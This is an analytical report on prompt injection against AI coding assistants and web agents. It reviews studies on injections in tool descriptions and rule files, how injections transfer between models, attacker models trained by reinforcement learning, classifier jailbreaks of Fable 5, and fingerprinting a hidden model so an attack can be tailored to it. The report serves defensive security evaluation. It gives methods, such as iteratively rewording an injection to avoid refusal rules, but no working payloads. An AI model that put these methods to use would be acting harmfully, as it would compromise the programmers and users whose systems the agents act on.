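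An attacker might be able to exploit the difference between models by planting text about hacking in a shared code repository. Because the classifiers check files and web pages, that text could move an innocent programmer's session from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. A programmer working on security software could also trigger the switch by accident. An injection elsewhere in the repository might then be more likely to work, since Opus 4.8 was about five times as likely as Fable 5 to follow injections in Anthropic's coding test with safeguards. In a browser with the June safeguards, the same switch would have made the attack harder. Nobody appears to have published a test of this two-step attack, and the notice about the switch might alert the user.

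### Reasoning that passes between models

Switching models mid-conversation can also create a risk, depending on what data the second model receives from the first. The August 2026 paper *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that data passed between sibling models can expose the stronger model through the weaker one.

Anthropic's documentation describes limits on this kind of transfer. Its models' reasoning travels with the conversation in "thinking blocks", and the service drops any blocks that the next model isn't allowed to read. In general, reasoning can pass to an equal or stronger model but not to a weaker one. Only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's blocks, so an Opus model that takes over gets none of that reasoning. Opus 5.5 can read Sonnet 5.5's blocks on some platforms, but Sonnet 5 can't. If a classifier interrupts an answer while it is streaming,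 the replacement model receives the visible text written so far, without the reasoning behind it. Anthropic doesn't describe these rules as a response to the paper.

### The dispute over Fable 5

The first complaint about Fable 5 was that one of its safeguards was invisible to users. Anthropic said in the system card at launch that the model would, without telling the user, limit its effectiveness on requests related to building frontier language models. Willison reported that this caused an outcry. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting requests about building frontier models altogether.

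A more serious dispute followed on 12 June, three days after the launch, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter did not detail the government's concern. It called the finding a narrow jailbreak involving minor, previously known flaws, and argued that recalling models for such findings would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

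After more than two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, Amazon's researchers could have gotten the same results from the fallback model without the bypass.

This is a good argument about the examples in the report, but it doesn't fully answer the government's apparent concern. A technique that gets past a classifier on an easy flaw might also work on a hard one, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. Anthropic says the technique revealed no abilities specific to its strongest models. It also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Much of the public account of Amazon's findings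 also comes from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, for example, relies on the company for its description of how serious the bypass was.

Earlier tests had shown that the safeguards were strong but not perfect. Anthropic reported that a public contest to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. Within a few hours of testing Fable 5's safeguards, UK AISI researchers found a jailbreak that worked on single cyber requests. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to carry out a complete one.

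The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well it handles variations. The company also acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

That made an existing complaint worse. Anthropic had said on 12 June that many users considered the safeguards too broad. At launch, it had reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but the rate varied widely between users. Biologists were especially affected because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mainly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology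 and molecular design queries still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports Anthropic's claim that the classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often, with little change in measured resistance to attack. On the benchmark FrontierBench, their trigger rate fell from 42% to 5%. The classifiers on OpenAI's competing model Sol never triggered there, which suggests that even 5% may be higher than necessary for that kind of work.

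## Prompt injection in coding assistants with interchangeable models

Coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot edit files, install packages and run commands on a programmer's computer. They also read a lot of text that the programmer didn't write, such as other people's code and the descriptions of add-on tools, any of which can carry an indirect prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) catalogues 42 attack techniques.

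The user or an automatic setting can change a coding assistant's underlying model at any time, so an attacker who plants an injection in a shared file has to write it without knowing which model will process it.

### What changes with the model and what stays

Cursor describes its assistant as a combination of instructions, tools and a model. Picking a new model from the menu seems to change only the model, but Cursor adjusts the instructions and tools as well. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain that the company spends weeks adapting the software around a new model before launch. Several things can differ afterwards:

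- **Tool-call format.** OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string with another. Cursor gives each model the format it knows, because models make more mistakes with an unfamiliar one.
- **System prompt.** Cursor writes different prompts for different providers and even for different versions of a model. Its list of adjustments for OpenAI's Codex models, published by Cursor (2025), includes "biasing the model to take action".
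- **Instruction-following habits.** Heule and Katz find OpenAI's models more literal, and Claude more tolerant of imprecise instructions.
- **Refusal training.** This differs from developer to developer.

Any of these could determine whether an injection succeeds. Malicious text that imitates one system prompt's style may look out of place beside another, and a system prompt that encourages a model to act without asking may also make it quicker to act on an attacker's instruction.

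When a coding assistant switches models, it can still open a terminal with the same permissions, and it still reads the same repositories, rule files and tool descriptions. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that relies only on the tools and their permissions. The attacker controls updates to a tool that the user has already approved. The updated tool does its usual job and returns normal results, but its code also steals credentials or changes files. The model receives no malicious instruction that it could refuse. Across seven assistants and several models, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time, and the assistants still completed 95.9% of their legitimate tasks.

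Cursor's editing tool changes with the model, so a rule that requires approval for one editing tool would need to cover its replacement too. After a switch mid-conversation, the new model also receives a history that another model produced. If the first model read an injection and ignored it, the injected text may still be in that history when the second model reads it. Cursor has tried summarising the conversation at the switch, which might remove the injection or repeat it.

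### Which model will read the injection

Cursor's *Available models* lists the company's own models, Grok 4.7 and Composer, alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the cheapest plans include only Cursor's own. Users can also let Auto choose the model. According to a reply from Cursor in the forum thread *Hello Guys*, Auto can switch models between steps in a session. Another reply, in *Is there a way to know what model is selected*, says that Auto doesn't show which model it picked for each request, although a usage page lists the models used.

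In practice, requests may go to fewer models than the menu lists. In the thread *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, a user complained that Auto had started sending nearly all their requests to Composer 2.5.

Copilot's automatic setting, Auto, chooses from a changing list of models. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) gave five examples of models that Auto used in the VS Code editor. In June 2026, GitHub gave four examples for its website and mobile app, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 was on both lists. Auto also chooses among four models in OpenAI's Codex and five in Anthropic's Claude agent, both of which Copilot users can run. GitHub says individual subscribers may also receive "evaluation models" unless they turn them off.

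### QueryIPI: an injection in a tool description

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QueryIPI*, measured how the same injection performs on different models. The attacker persuades a programmer to connect a malicious tool to their coding assistant. The injection is in the tool's description, which the assistant adds to the prompt so that the model knows what the tool does. The injection is meant to make the assistant run a harmful command with its own command tool, whatever the user has asked for. The user doesn't need to call the malicious tool.

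Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the assistant's system prompt and full list of tools, and can observe its responses. They call this white-box access, although the attacker doesn't know the model's internal parameters. The assumption is reasonable because some assistants are open source and the prompts of others have leaked.

The search for a good description starts from a random string. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model reads the leaked prompt and writes two new versions of the description. A second model scores how close each version gets the assistant to running the command, and the search keeps the best one. If the assistant ignored the description, the first model makes it more prominent in the next round. If the assistant refused, the first model tries to avoid the safety rule that caused the refusal.

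In tests with two training questions, descriptions written without the leaked prompt worked 20% of the time on average, compared with 70% for those written with the full prompt. Related public prompts were just as useful, at 71%.

Xie and colleagues simulated five assistants using their leaked prompts and ran the simulations on Claude 4 Sonnet. They paired each of ten harmful commands with ten user questions, giving 100 test cases per assistant. They judged only the assistant's first response and didn't run the tools, so the attack success rate is the share of cases in which the assistant tried to run the command. The questions came from general chatbot conversations, so many were probably unlike a programmer's usual requests.

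The researchers developed the descriptions on Claude using eight training questions, then tested them unchanged on three other models. The figures in brackets are for a baseline attack, a hand-written description from their earlier work.

| Simulated assistant | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Grok-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 92% (38%) | 61% (6%) | 52% (13%) | 21% (13%) |
| Copilot | 85% (78%) | 0% (0%) | 1% (0%) | 0% (1%) |
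| Cline | 95% (35%) | 95% (55%) | 14% (10%) | 23% (20%) |
| Trae | 89% (78%) | 29% (3%) | 24% (19%) | 2% (4%) |
| Windsurf | 73% (20%) | 15% (0%) | 13% (0%) | 34% (5%) |
| Average | 87% (50%) | 40% (13%) | 21% (8%) | 16% (9%) |

Across the 15 combinations with a new model, QueryIPI succeeded 26% of the time on average, compared with 10% for the baseline. Its success rate varied widely, with three combinations above 50% and seven at 15% or below. On Cline, the attack worked as well with GPT-5 as with Claude, but on Copilot its success rate fell from 85% to almost zero with every new model.

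### Why the attack failed on Copilot

Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to Copilot's prompt, which runs all the tool descriptions together in one unstructured line. They argue that the search had fitted the injection to how Claude parsed that line, and that the other models parsed it differently.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Overfitting by the search can't fully explain the drop, because the hand-written baseline also fell on Copilot, from 78% to 1% or less, and no automatic search had fitted it to Claude. The other models may still have responded to the line differently.

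The results on Trae are another difficulty, because they show that large drops can evidently happen without the single-line formatting, which Xie and colleagues describe as unique to Copilot. On Trae, QueryIPI fell from 89% to 2% when Gemini replaced Claude, and the baseline fell from 78% to 3% with GPT-5.

The new models may also have struggled to use any tool described in that line. The 0% would then mean that the simulated assistant was partly broken, and it would be little evidence of how secure a real one is. Cursor's practice suggests that a company would notice such a fault and adapt the prompt before offering the model to customers, and the repaired assistant might be easier to attack.

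A better test would put each of Copilot's tool descriptions on its own line and repeat the attack with all four models. If the injection then worked on GPT-5, the formatting probably caused the earlier failure, and putting all of Cline's descriptions on one line should have the opposite effect. Each model should also complete some ordinary tasks with legitimate tools, to show that the assistant works. Xie and colleagues report none of these controls.

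They also didn't repeat the search with GPT-5 behind Copilot. Text developed on Claude worked 0% of the time there, but text developed for GPT-5 might have worked. They tried the attack on the real products too, where it worked 50% of the time on average and 41% of the time on Copilot. If the simulation is accurate, the real Copilot was probably running a Claude model during that test.

### The target is a pair

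The results make it hard to score the security of an assistant or a model on its own. The overall average attack success rate for the three new models is 26%. GPT-5's average is 14 points higher and Cline's is 18 points higher, so if each contributed a fixed amount, Cline with GPT-5 would have a rate of 58%. The measured rate was 95%. The same method predicts about 35% for Windsurf with GPT-5 and 11% for Windsurf with Gemini, but the measured rates were 15% and 34%, respectively.

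GPT-5 was the easiest of the three new models to attack overall, but not in Windsurf. The attacker's target is therefore a combination of assistant and model, and text that works against one combination may not work against another with the same assistant or the same model.

This makes uniform attacks harder, but the protection weakens over repeated sessions. Suppose Copilot chose at random among the four models in the table for each new session. The chance of a successful attack in one session would be the average of 85%, 0%, 1% and 0%, or 21.5%. But a malicious tool stays connected and its description enters the prompt every time, so the attacker can wait for a session that uses a vulnerable model. Over five sessions, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.785⁵, or about 70%.

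### Changing one part at a time

Several studies from 2026 vary the model while keeping the assistant fixed, or vary the assistant while keeping the model fixed. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive. Rule files tell an assistant how to write code for a project, and programmers often download them from strangers. The attacker adds an instruction to the file that makes the assistant replace a well-known package with a malicious one. Wang and colleagues developed the instruction on the open-source assistant OpenHands with the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, then reused it on other pairs of assistant and model.

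The table shows the share of tasks in which the assistant imported the malicious package instead of pandas, a popular data analysis package.

| Assistant | Underlying model | Malicious package imported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 99% |
| OpenHands | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 98% |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84% |
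| OpenCode | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 85% |
| Aider | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50% |
| Cursor | Auto | 98% |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 96% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% |

The rate ranged from 28% to 100% across models when the assistant was OpenHands, and from 50% to 99% across assistants when the model was Qwen3-Coder-30B. The ranking of assistants also depended on the package. Aider was the most resistant of the six when the target was pandas, but it imported the malicious substitute for the plotting package Matplotlib in 98% of tasks, more than any other assistant. The results for a third package, NumPy, need more caution because Wang and colleagues report 25% for OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B in one comparison and 82% in another.

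When Wang and colleagues tested different models in the same assistant, the more capable models were generally easier to attack. They suggest that these models follow rule files more faithfully, including the malicious parts. Upgrading an assistant to a more capable model may therefore make this attack more effective. They found no such relationship when they kept the model and changed the assistant.

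The attack also carried over much better than QueryIPI did. A likely reason is that a rule file is supposed to contain instructions, whereas a tool description is supposed to describe a tool. In an earlier test in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), injections in rule files also worked with Cursor's Auto mode, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, looks safer in the table partly because the malicious package wasn't installed. In a closer examination of 87 NumPy tasks, the attack succeeded in 27. In another 33, the assistant wrote the malicious package into its code, found that it was missing and went back to the real one. It recognised the attack and refused in only 16. The same assistant and model might do considerably worse in an environment that installs missing packages automatically.

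In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in real repositories and asked assistants to work on them. Their main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of cases when the user asked the assistant to run the project's tests, but in 8.6% when the user asked for a bug fix. Running tests remained the most dangerous task when they repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

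Risk still varied considerably. Codex was the easiest to attack, whichever GPT model it ran. OpenCode was harder to attack than Codex when both ran GPT-5.4, so the assistant must account for some of the difference. Claude Code was the most resistant, but it also ran a different model, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant or the model was responsible.

The choice of model sometimes affects whether an injection succeeds more than the attacker's wording does. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) reports 160 trials that varied the model and the attacker's framing of the request but kept the task and injection point fixed. The model accounted for most of the variation in success rate, while changing the framing typically changed the rate for a given model by less than 20 percentage points.

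Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal these differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the assistant around a fixed model altered the share of tasks solved by at most eight percentage points. In the pandas test, changing the assistant altered the attack's success rate by up to 49 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tasks. Still, two assistants that seem equally good at programming could differ in how easily a stranger can control them.

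### What to retest after a swap

An operator who changes the model needs to test the new combination of assistant and model for prompt injection, using the system prompt, tools and settings that programmers will use. Good results from the model's developer, or from the same model in another assistant, aren't enough. If an automatic setting can choose among several models, the operator needs to test each one, along with any fallback model. Models that run subagents need testing too. Cursor, for example, lets users choose which model a subagent runs on.

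Repeating the old attacks is a sensible start, but an old attack may fail only because it was written for the previous model. The operator also needs someone to develop new attacks against the new combination of assistant and model. Replaying the old text against Copilot with GPT-5 would have given a 0% success rate, but it would not have shown how well new attacks would work.

Tests should include ordinary tasks, to check that a low attack success rate isn't caused by an assistant failing to use its tools or running out of time. *EVOMAL* (2026), which ran one attack on several assistants while holding the model fixed, had to allow DeepSeek V4 up to 50 turns to finish in Claude Code, whereas Sonnet 4.6 finished within the default limit. With a lower limit, DeepSeek could have appeared to resist the attack when it had only run out of turns.

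Testers should also record separately whether the assistant attempted the harmful action, whether the action took effect and whether the user received a warning in time. Zhu and colleagues found that adding security rules made assistants warn users more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the malicious code had run. Counting every warning as a successful defence would hide this problem.

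If an attack fails in all 100 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An assistant used across a company might read the same malicious description thousands of times, and a 3% rate would mean about 30 successful attacks per thousand reads. The uncertainty is greater if the trials reuse a few injections, as QueryIPI's did with ten commands.

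Testing every pair on every task quickly requires a large number of tests, so it makes sense to start with tasks that have been risky under several models, such as running tests in an unfamiliar repository. Permissions and the code of connected tools need checking whenever they change, even if the model stays the same. Operators can also reduce the work by keeping to one model. Cursor recommends that users who want predictable behaviour choose a model by hand, and security test results are much easier to interpret when the tested model is still in use.

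## How far injections carry from one model to another

An attacker who doesn't know which model will read an injection can either write one text and hope it works on many models, or find out which model the application uses and write for that one.

### The transfer rate

The transfer rate from model A to model B is the share of attacks that succeeded on A which also succeed on B:

transfer rate from A to B = attacks that succeed on both ÷ attacks that succeed on A

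Suppose researchers try the same 100 injections on two models, A and B. If 10 succeed on A, 40 on B, and 8 on both, the transfer rate is 80% from A to B (8 of 10) but only 20% from B to A (8 of 40). The rate from B to A could not have been higher than 25%, because only 10 injections worked on A.

Comparing a transfer rate with chance shows how much the two models' weaknesses overlap. An injection picked at random from the 100 has a 40% chance of working on B and a 10% chance of working on A. If it has already worked on the other model, these chances double to 80% and 20%. The factor of increase, here two, is always the same in both directions.

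### Web agents in the TRAP benchmark

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested agents that operate a web browser for a user. The agents worked on copies of six sites: Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. The researchers paired each of 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up the details of a calendar event, with 35 injections, for 630 test cases. Each injection combined one of seven ways people persuade each other, such as an appeal to authority, with one of five known techniques for manipulating language models. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked a button or link that led to a malicious site.

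Across all six models, 25% of the attacks succeeded. The table shows the transfer rates as percentages, with the models ordered by how many injections worked on them. The counts for Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemini were calculated from the published percentages.

| Worked on | Injections | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
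| GPT-5 | 80 | – | 73.8 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 82.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 56.7 | – | 77.9 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 56.2 | 63.3 | – | 69.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 38.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 | – | 67.3 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 32.8 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 59.9 | – | 76.0 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 26.0 | 29.3 | 39.2 | 47.6 | 53.5 | – | 39.1 |

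Korgul and colleagues conclude that injections developed against a more robust model transfer better to other models. An attacker could therefore start with the most robust agent and expect the resulting injections to work on weaker ones.

Much of this pattern follows from how many injections succeeded on each model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 share 71 successful injections, which is 88.8% of GPT-5's 80 but only 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's 273. Even if all 80 had worked on DeepSeek-R1, the transfer rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 would have been only 29.3%. Across all the models, the more injections succeeded on a model, the lower its average transfer rate.

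Llama 4 Maverick's injections had the second-highest average transfer rate, but the model completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks even without an attack. It probably avoided many injections because it failed before it could click on anything, so robustness is not quite the right explanation for how well injections transfer.

The overlap between the models is still much larger than chance would produce. If their weaknesses were unrelated, GPT-5's injections would have worked on the other models about 28% of the time, rather than 82.5%. DeepSeek's would have worked 21% of the time, rather than 39.1%.

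However, the overlap may be due more to the injections' format and position than to their wording. Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 77 used a button. In a controlled test with the same email task, buttons worked 46% of the time on Claude and hyperlinks 6%, and the other two models tested showed similar gaps. On the LinkedIn copy, three open models followed more than half of the injections in a profile's "About" section, but at most 4% of those in a random post. An agent has to come across an injection before it can follow it, so placing one where agents are likely to see it helps on every model.

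Injections also succeeded more often when the researchers changed up to a fifth of the wording to mention the user's task. The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task. An attacker has to guess what the user will ask for, but doesn't need to know the model. The gains were uneven, and GPT-5 hardly became more vulnerable, though each of these figures is based on only 35 injections per model.

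The transfer rates are harder to interpret because each of the 630 cases ran only once per model, and an agent might click a button in one run and ignore it in the next. If only 90% of GPT-5's injections worked on GPT-5 a second time, a 90% transfer rate to Claude would be about as high as anyone could expect. When the researchers repeated 120 cases three times, the overall success rate changed by less than three percentage points, but different injections may have worked each time.

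### Models used as judges

An older study, *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025), found lower transfer rates. It tested attacks on models that grade answers or review code, with the attacker's instructions hidden in the text the model was judging. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a verdict.

The study grouped three small open models (two from the Gemma 3 family and one Llama 3.2) and compared them with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which it calls frontier models. Both are now long out of date. These are the transfer rates for four kinds of attack:

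| Direction | Plain instruction | Instruction after rare words | Misleading context | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to open | 62.6% | 50.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Open to frontier | 28.7% | 22.4% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| Frontier to open | 45.3% | 38.6% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Frontier to frontier | 25.2% | 20.8% | 29.4% | 31.8% |

Attacks again transferred better from the more robust models to the less robust ones than the other way round. The difference in success rates is enough to explain this. The automated search succeeded 68.1% of the time on the open models and 44.3% on the frontier models, so fewer attacks worked on the frontier models to begin with. Maloyan and Namiot instead suggest that the asymmetry reflects fundamental differences in architecture.

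The plain instruction worked on the open models 61.4% of the time overall, but only 45.3% of the time when it had already worked on a frontier model. This drop is hard to explain, since in TRAP success on one model made success on another much more likely. The study doesn't discuss it, but perhaps the transfer tests used a different selection of texts. The direction of the asymmetry is believable, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

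### An attacker model and six new targets

TRAP used fixed texts. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections, rewarding it whenever one worked. The last model the researchers trained it against was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They then used it, without further training, against six models it had never attacked.

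The tests came from AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 cases in which an agent works with GitHub or shopping sites, or does everyday tasks. The attacker model wrote ten injections for each case. In the table, "one try" is the share of all injections that worked, and "ten tries" is the share of cases in which at least one of the ten worked.

| Target | One try | Ten tries | Ten tries, GitHub | Ten tries, shopping |
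|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (used in training) | 18.3% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% |

A standard hand-written injection failed every time on five of the six new targets and worked 3.6% of the time on the Qwen model. The attacker model did no better before it was trained. The Qwen result is particularly discouraging because that model was trained with SecOPD, a method meant to make models resist attackers who adapt to them.

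These figures aren't transfer rates as defined above, because the attacker model writes a new text for each case and the percentages include cases in which it would have failed against GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacker's general ability to write injections carries over between target models, rather than a particular text. Blocking every injection seen on one model would therefore give an operator little protection on another.

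The researchers trained the attacker model only on the GitHub cases, so the shopping results better show how well it works on unfamiliar tasks. Against GPT-6 Luna, its success rate after ten tries fell from 80% on GitHub to 15% on shopping, but against DeepSeek it didn't fall. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, its attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra in 29.9% of cases within ten tries.

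Ten tries also helped less than the one-try rates would suggest. If each injection against GPT-6 Luna had an independent 21.4% chance of working, at least one of ten would work in 91% of cases. The measured rate was 47.3%, so the successes must cluster in certain cases, while nearly every injection fails in others. After several failures, an attacker would often do better to try a different task than to keep rewording the injection.

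The researchers called the models directly and ran the agents in a test environment. A finished product may add filters that would stop some of these injections.

### What developers' figures leave out

Developers also publish injection results for their own models, but a success rate for each model doesn't show how many attacks work on more than one. In the coding test from Anthropic's system card, for example, the rates without safeguards were 0.45% for Mythos 5 and 7.03% for Opus 4.8. If both models had faced the same injections, at most 6.4% of those that worked on Opus 4.8 could have worked on Mythos 5, while anywhere from 0% to 100% of those that worked on Mythos 5 could have worked on Opus 4.8. Even the 6.4% limit is uncertain, because the attackers kept refining their injections and the two models probably faced different ones.

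The results also depend on the attacker. Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.3 resists prompt injection better than Muse Spark 1.2, and Yin and colleagues tested both versions with two attackers:

| Attacker model | Muse Spark 1.2, one try | Muse Spark 1.3, one try |
|---|---|---|
| Trained up to GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| Trained further on Muse Spark 1.2 | 61.9% | 45.4% |

Both attackers had less success with the newer version, which supports Meta's claim. The update halved the first attacker's success rate but cut the second's by only about a quarter. A customer who saw only the 6.7% figure would badly underestimate the risk from someone who had practised on the previous version.

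### Shared training data

Different companies' models may share weaknesses because their developers train them on similar text. The most direct evidence comes from an attack other than injection. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for short prompts that make a model write extremely long answers, so that a few requests can exhaust a service's computing capacity.

They developed a set of prompts on a small Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on output from its reasoning model, R1. They then tried the same prompts on three groups of models:

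- On four other models based on Llama, the answers stayed below 800 tokens.
- On R1 itself and on Qwen models fine-tuned on the same R1 data, many answers passed 800 tokens, and some reached the test's limit of 4,096.
- On four unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Nemo, most answers stayed below 800 tokens.

The prompts therefore worked better on models with the same fine-tuning data than on models from the same family. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning probably introduced the weakness.

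Another possible explanation is that the prompts exploit long reasoning, whatever data produced it. R1 and the models fine-tuned on its output reason at length before they answer, which most of the comparison models don't do. The researchers did attack an unrelated reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with prompts they had developed for that model. Trying the Llama prompts on it would have been a better test of whether the shared data mattered.

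Shared training data could also help injections carry over, just as triggers carried well between routers that had learned from the same votes. But Yin and colleagues' attacker model, which had trained on OpenAI's models, succeeded more than three times as often on DeepSeek-V4-Flash as on OpenAI's own GPT-6 Luna. How well a model resists injections in general seems to matter more than how closely it is related to the model the attacker practised on.

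Injections might carry over even between models that had no training data in common. Developers train all agents to follow instructions and finish tasks, so any agent may click when injected text presents the click as a necessary step. Researchers could separate the explanations by fine-tuning copies of one base model on different sets of instructions and testing whether injections carry better between copies that share a set, but none of these studies did so.

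### Identifying the hidden model

An attacker who doesn't want to rely on transfer has to find out which model will read the injection. Some applications, such as Copilot, display the model's name. Asking the model is less reliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a wrong answer about their name or developer. Several answered that they were ChatGPT or another OpenAI model, perhaps because their training data included output from OpenAI's models.

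Fingerprinting identifies a model from the way it answers a set of questions. The LLMmap tool sends an application up to eight questions, and a trained classifier compares the answers with those of known models. A good question gets answers that differ between models but stay similar for the same model when its system prompt or settings change. Questions about a model's own training can work well even if the model makes up its answers, because different models make up different answers.

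Pasquini and colleagues report that the tool identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy in tests on simulated applications with varied system prompts and settings.

Later tests have been less favourable. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, hid 12 models behind 18 system prompts, including long ones written for realistic services, and tried to identify each from a list of 27 candidates. These are the results for LLMmap, for a rival method called ZeroPrint and for their own method:

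| Method | Correct at first guess | Correct model in top three |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 63.9% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 69.0% |
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 90.3% |

Random guessing would be right 3.7% of the time, so LLMmap still provides useful information. Its accuracy rose to 57.4% when the researchers gave it reference answers collected under many system prompts and reduced the list to 12 candidates.

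LLMmap's questions are also conspicuous. One common filter flagged three of the eight as prompt injections, and another flagged four as jailbreaks. AdaptPrint avoids this by asking ordinary questions about the application's subject. It asks every candidate model the same questions, has the candidates continue the hidden model's answer from partway through, and compares the responses to a follow-up question. Its best guess is the candidate whose text is most similar overall. The full method sends six queries to the application and costs about four cents per target.

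The 80.6% figure comes from the method's own developers, who tried the method on only one real service, a chatbot that already disclosed its model. Most of the candidate models were small or cheap, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method distinguishes the most capable ones.

Other work supports some caution about identifying models from their output. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which introduced ZeroPrint, notes that methods based only on a model's output are less reliable than those with access to its parameters, because the output varies at random. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap for a different task, tracing suspect models to the models they came from, and LLMmap's first guess was right for 5 of 22 suspect models.

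A router makes fingerprinting harder. If it split requests at random between two models, all eight of LLMmap's questions would reach the same model less than 1% of the time, and two questions would do so half the time. Real routers don't choose at random, and Li, Zhang and Meng expect two questions on the same topic to reach the same model more than half the time. They acknowledge that routing could make their method less reliable, but they didn't test whether it does.

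Even if an attacker correctly fingerprints the model that answers their own questions, the injection may reach a different one. It arrives during someone else's task, which the router may send to another model, or the user may have picked another model from the menu.

### Tailoring an attack or relying on transfer

An attacker who knows which model an application uses can test injections on it outside the application. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker can download an open model and use its parameters to search for an injection. A closed model is usually available through its developer's API, where the attacker can run many tests without alerting the application's operator.

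Further training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker model's success rate on single tries to 61.9%, from 14.2% when it relied on transfer. QueryIPI's injections showed a similar gap between Claude, which the researchers used to develop them, and the other models.

A rough calculation shows how reliable fingerprinting has to be. Let f be the chance of identifying the model correctly, and assume that an injection tailored to the wrong model never works. With the Muse Spark figures, tailoring is better if:

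f × 61.9% > 14.2%

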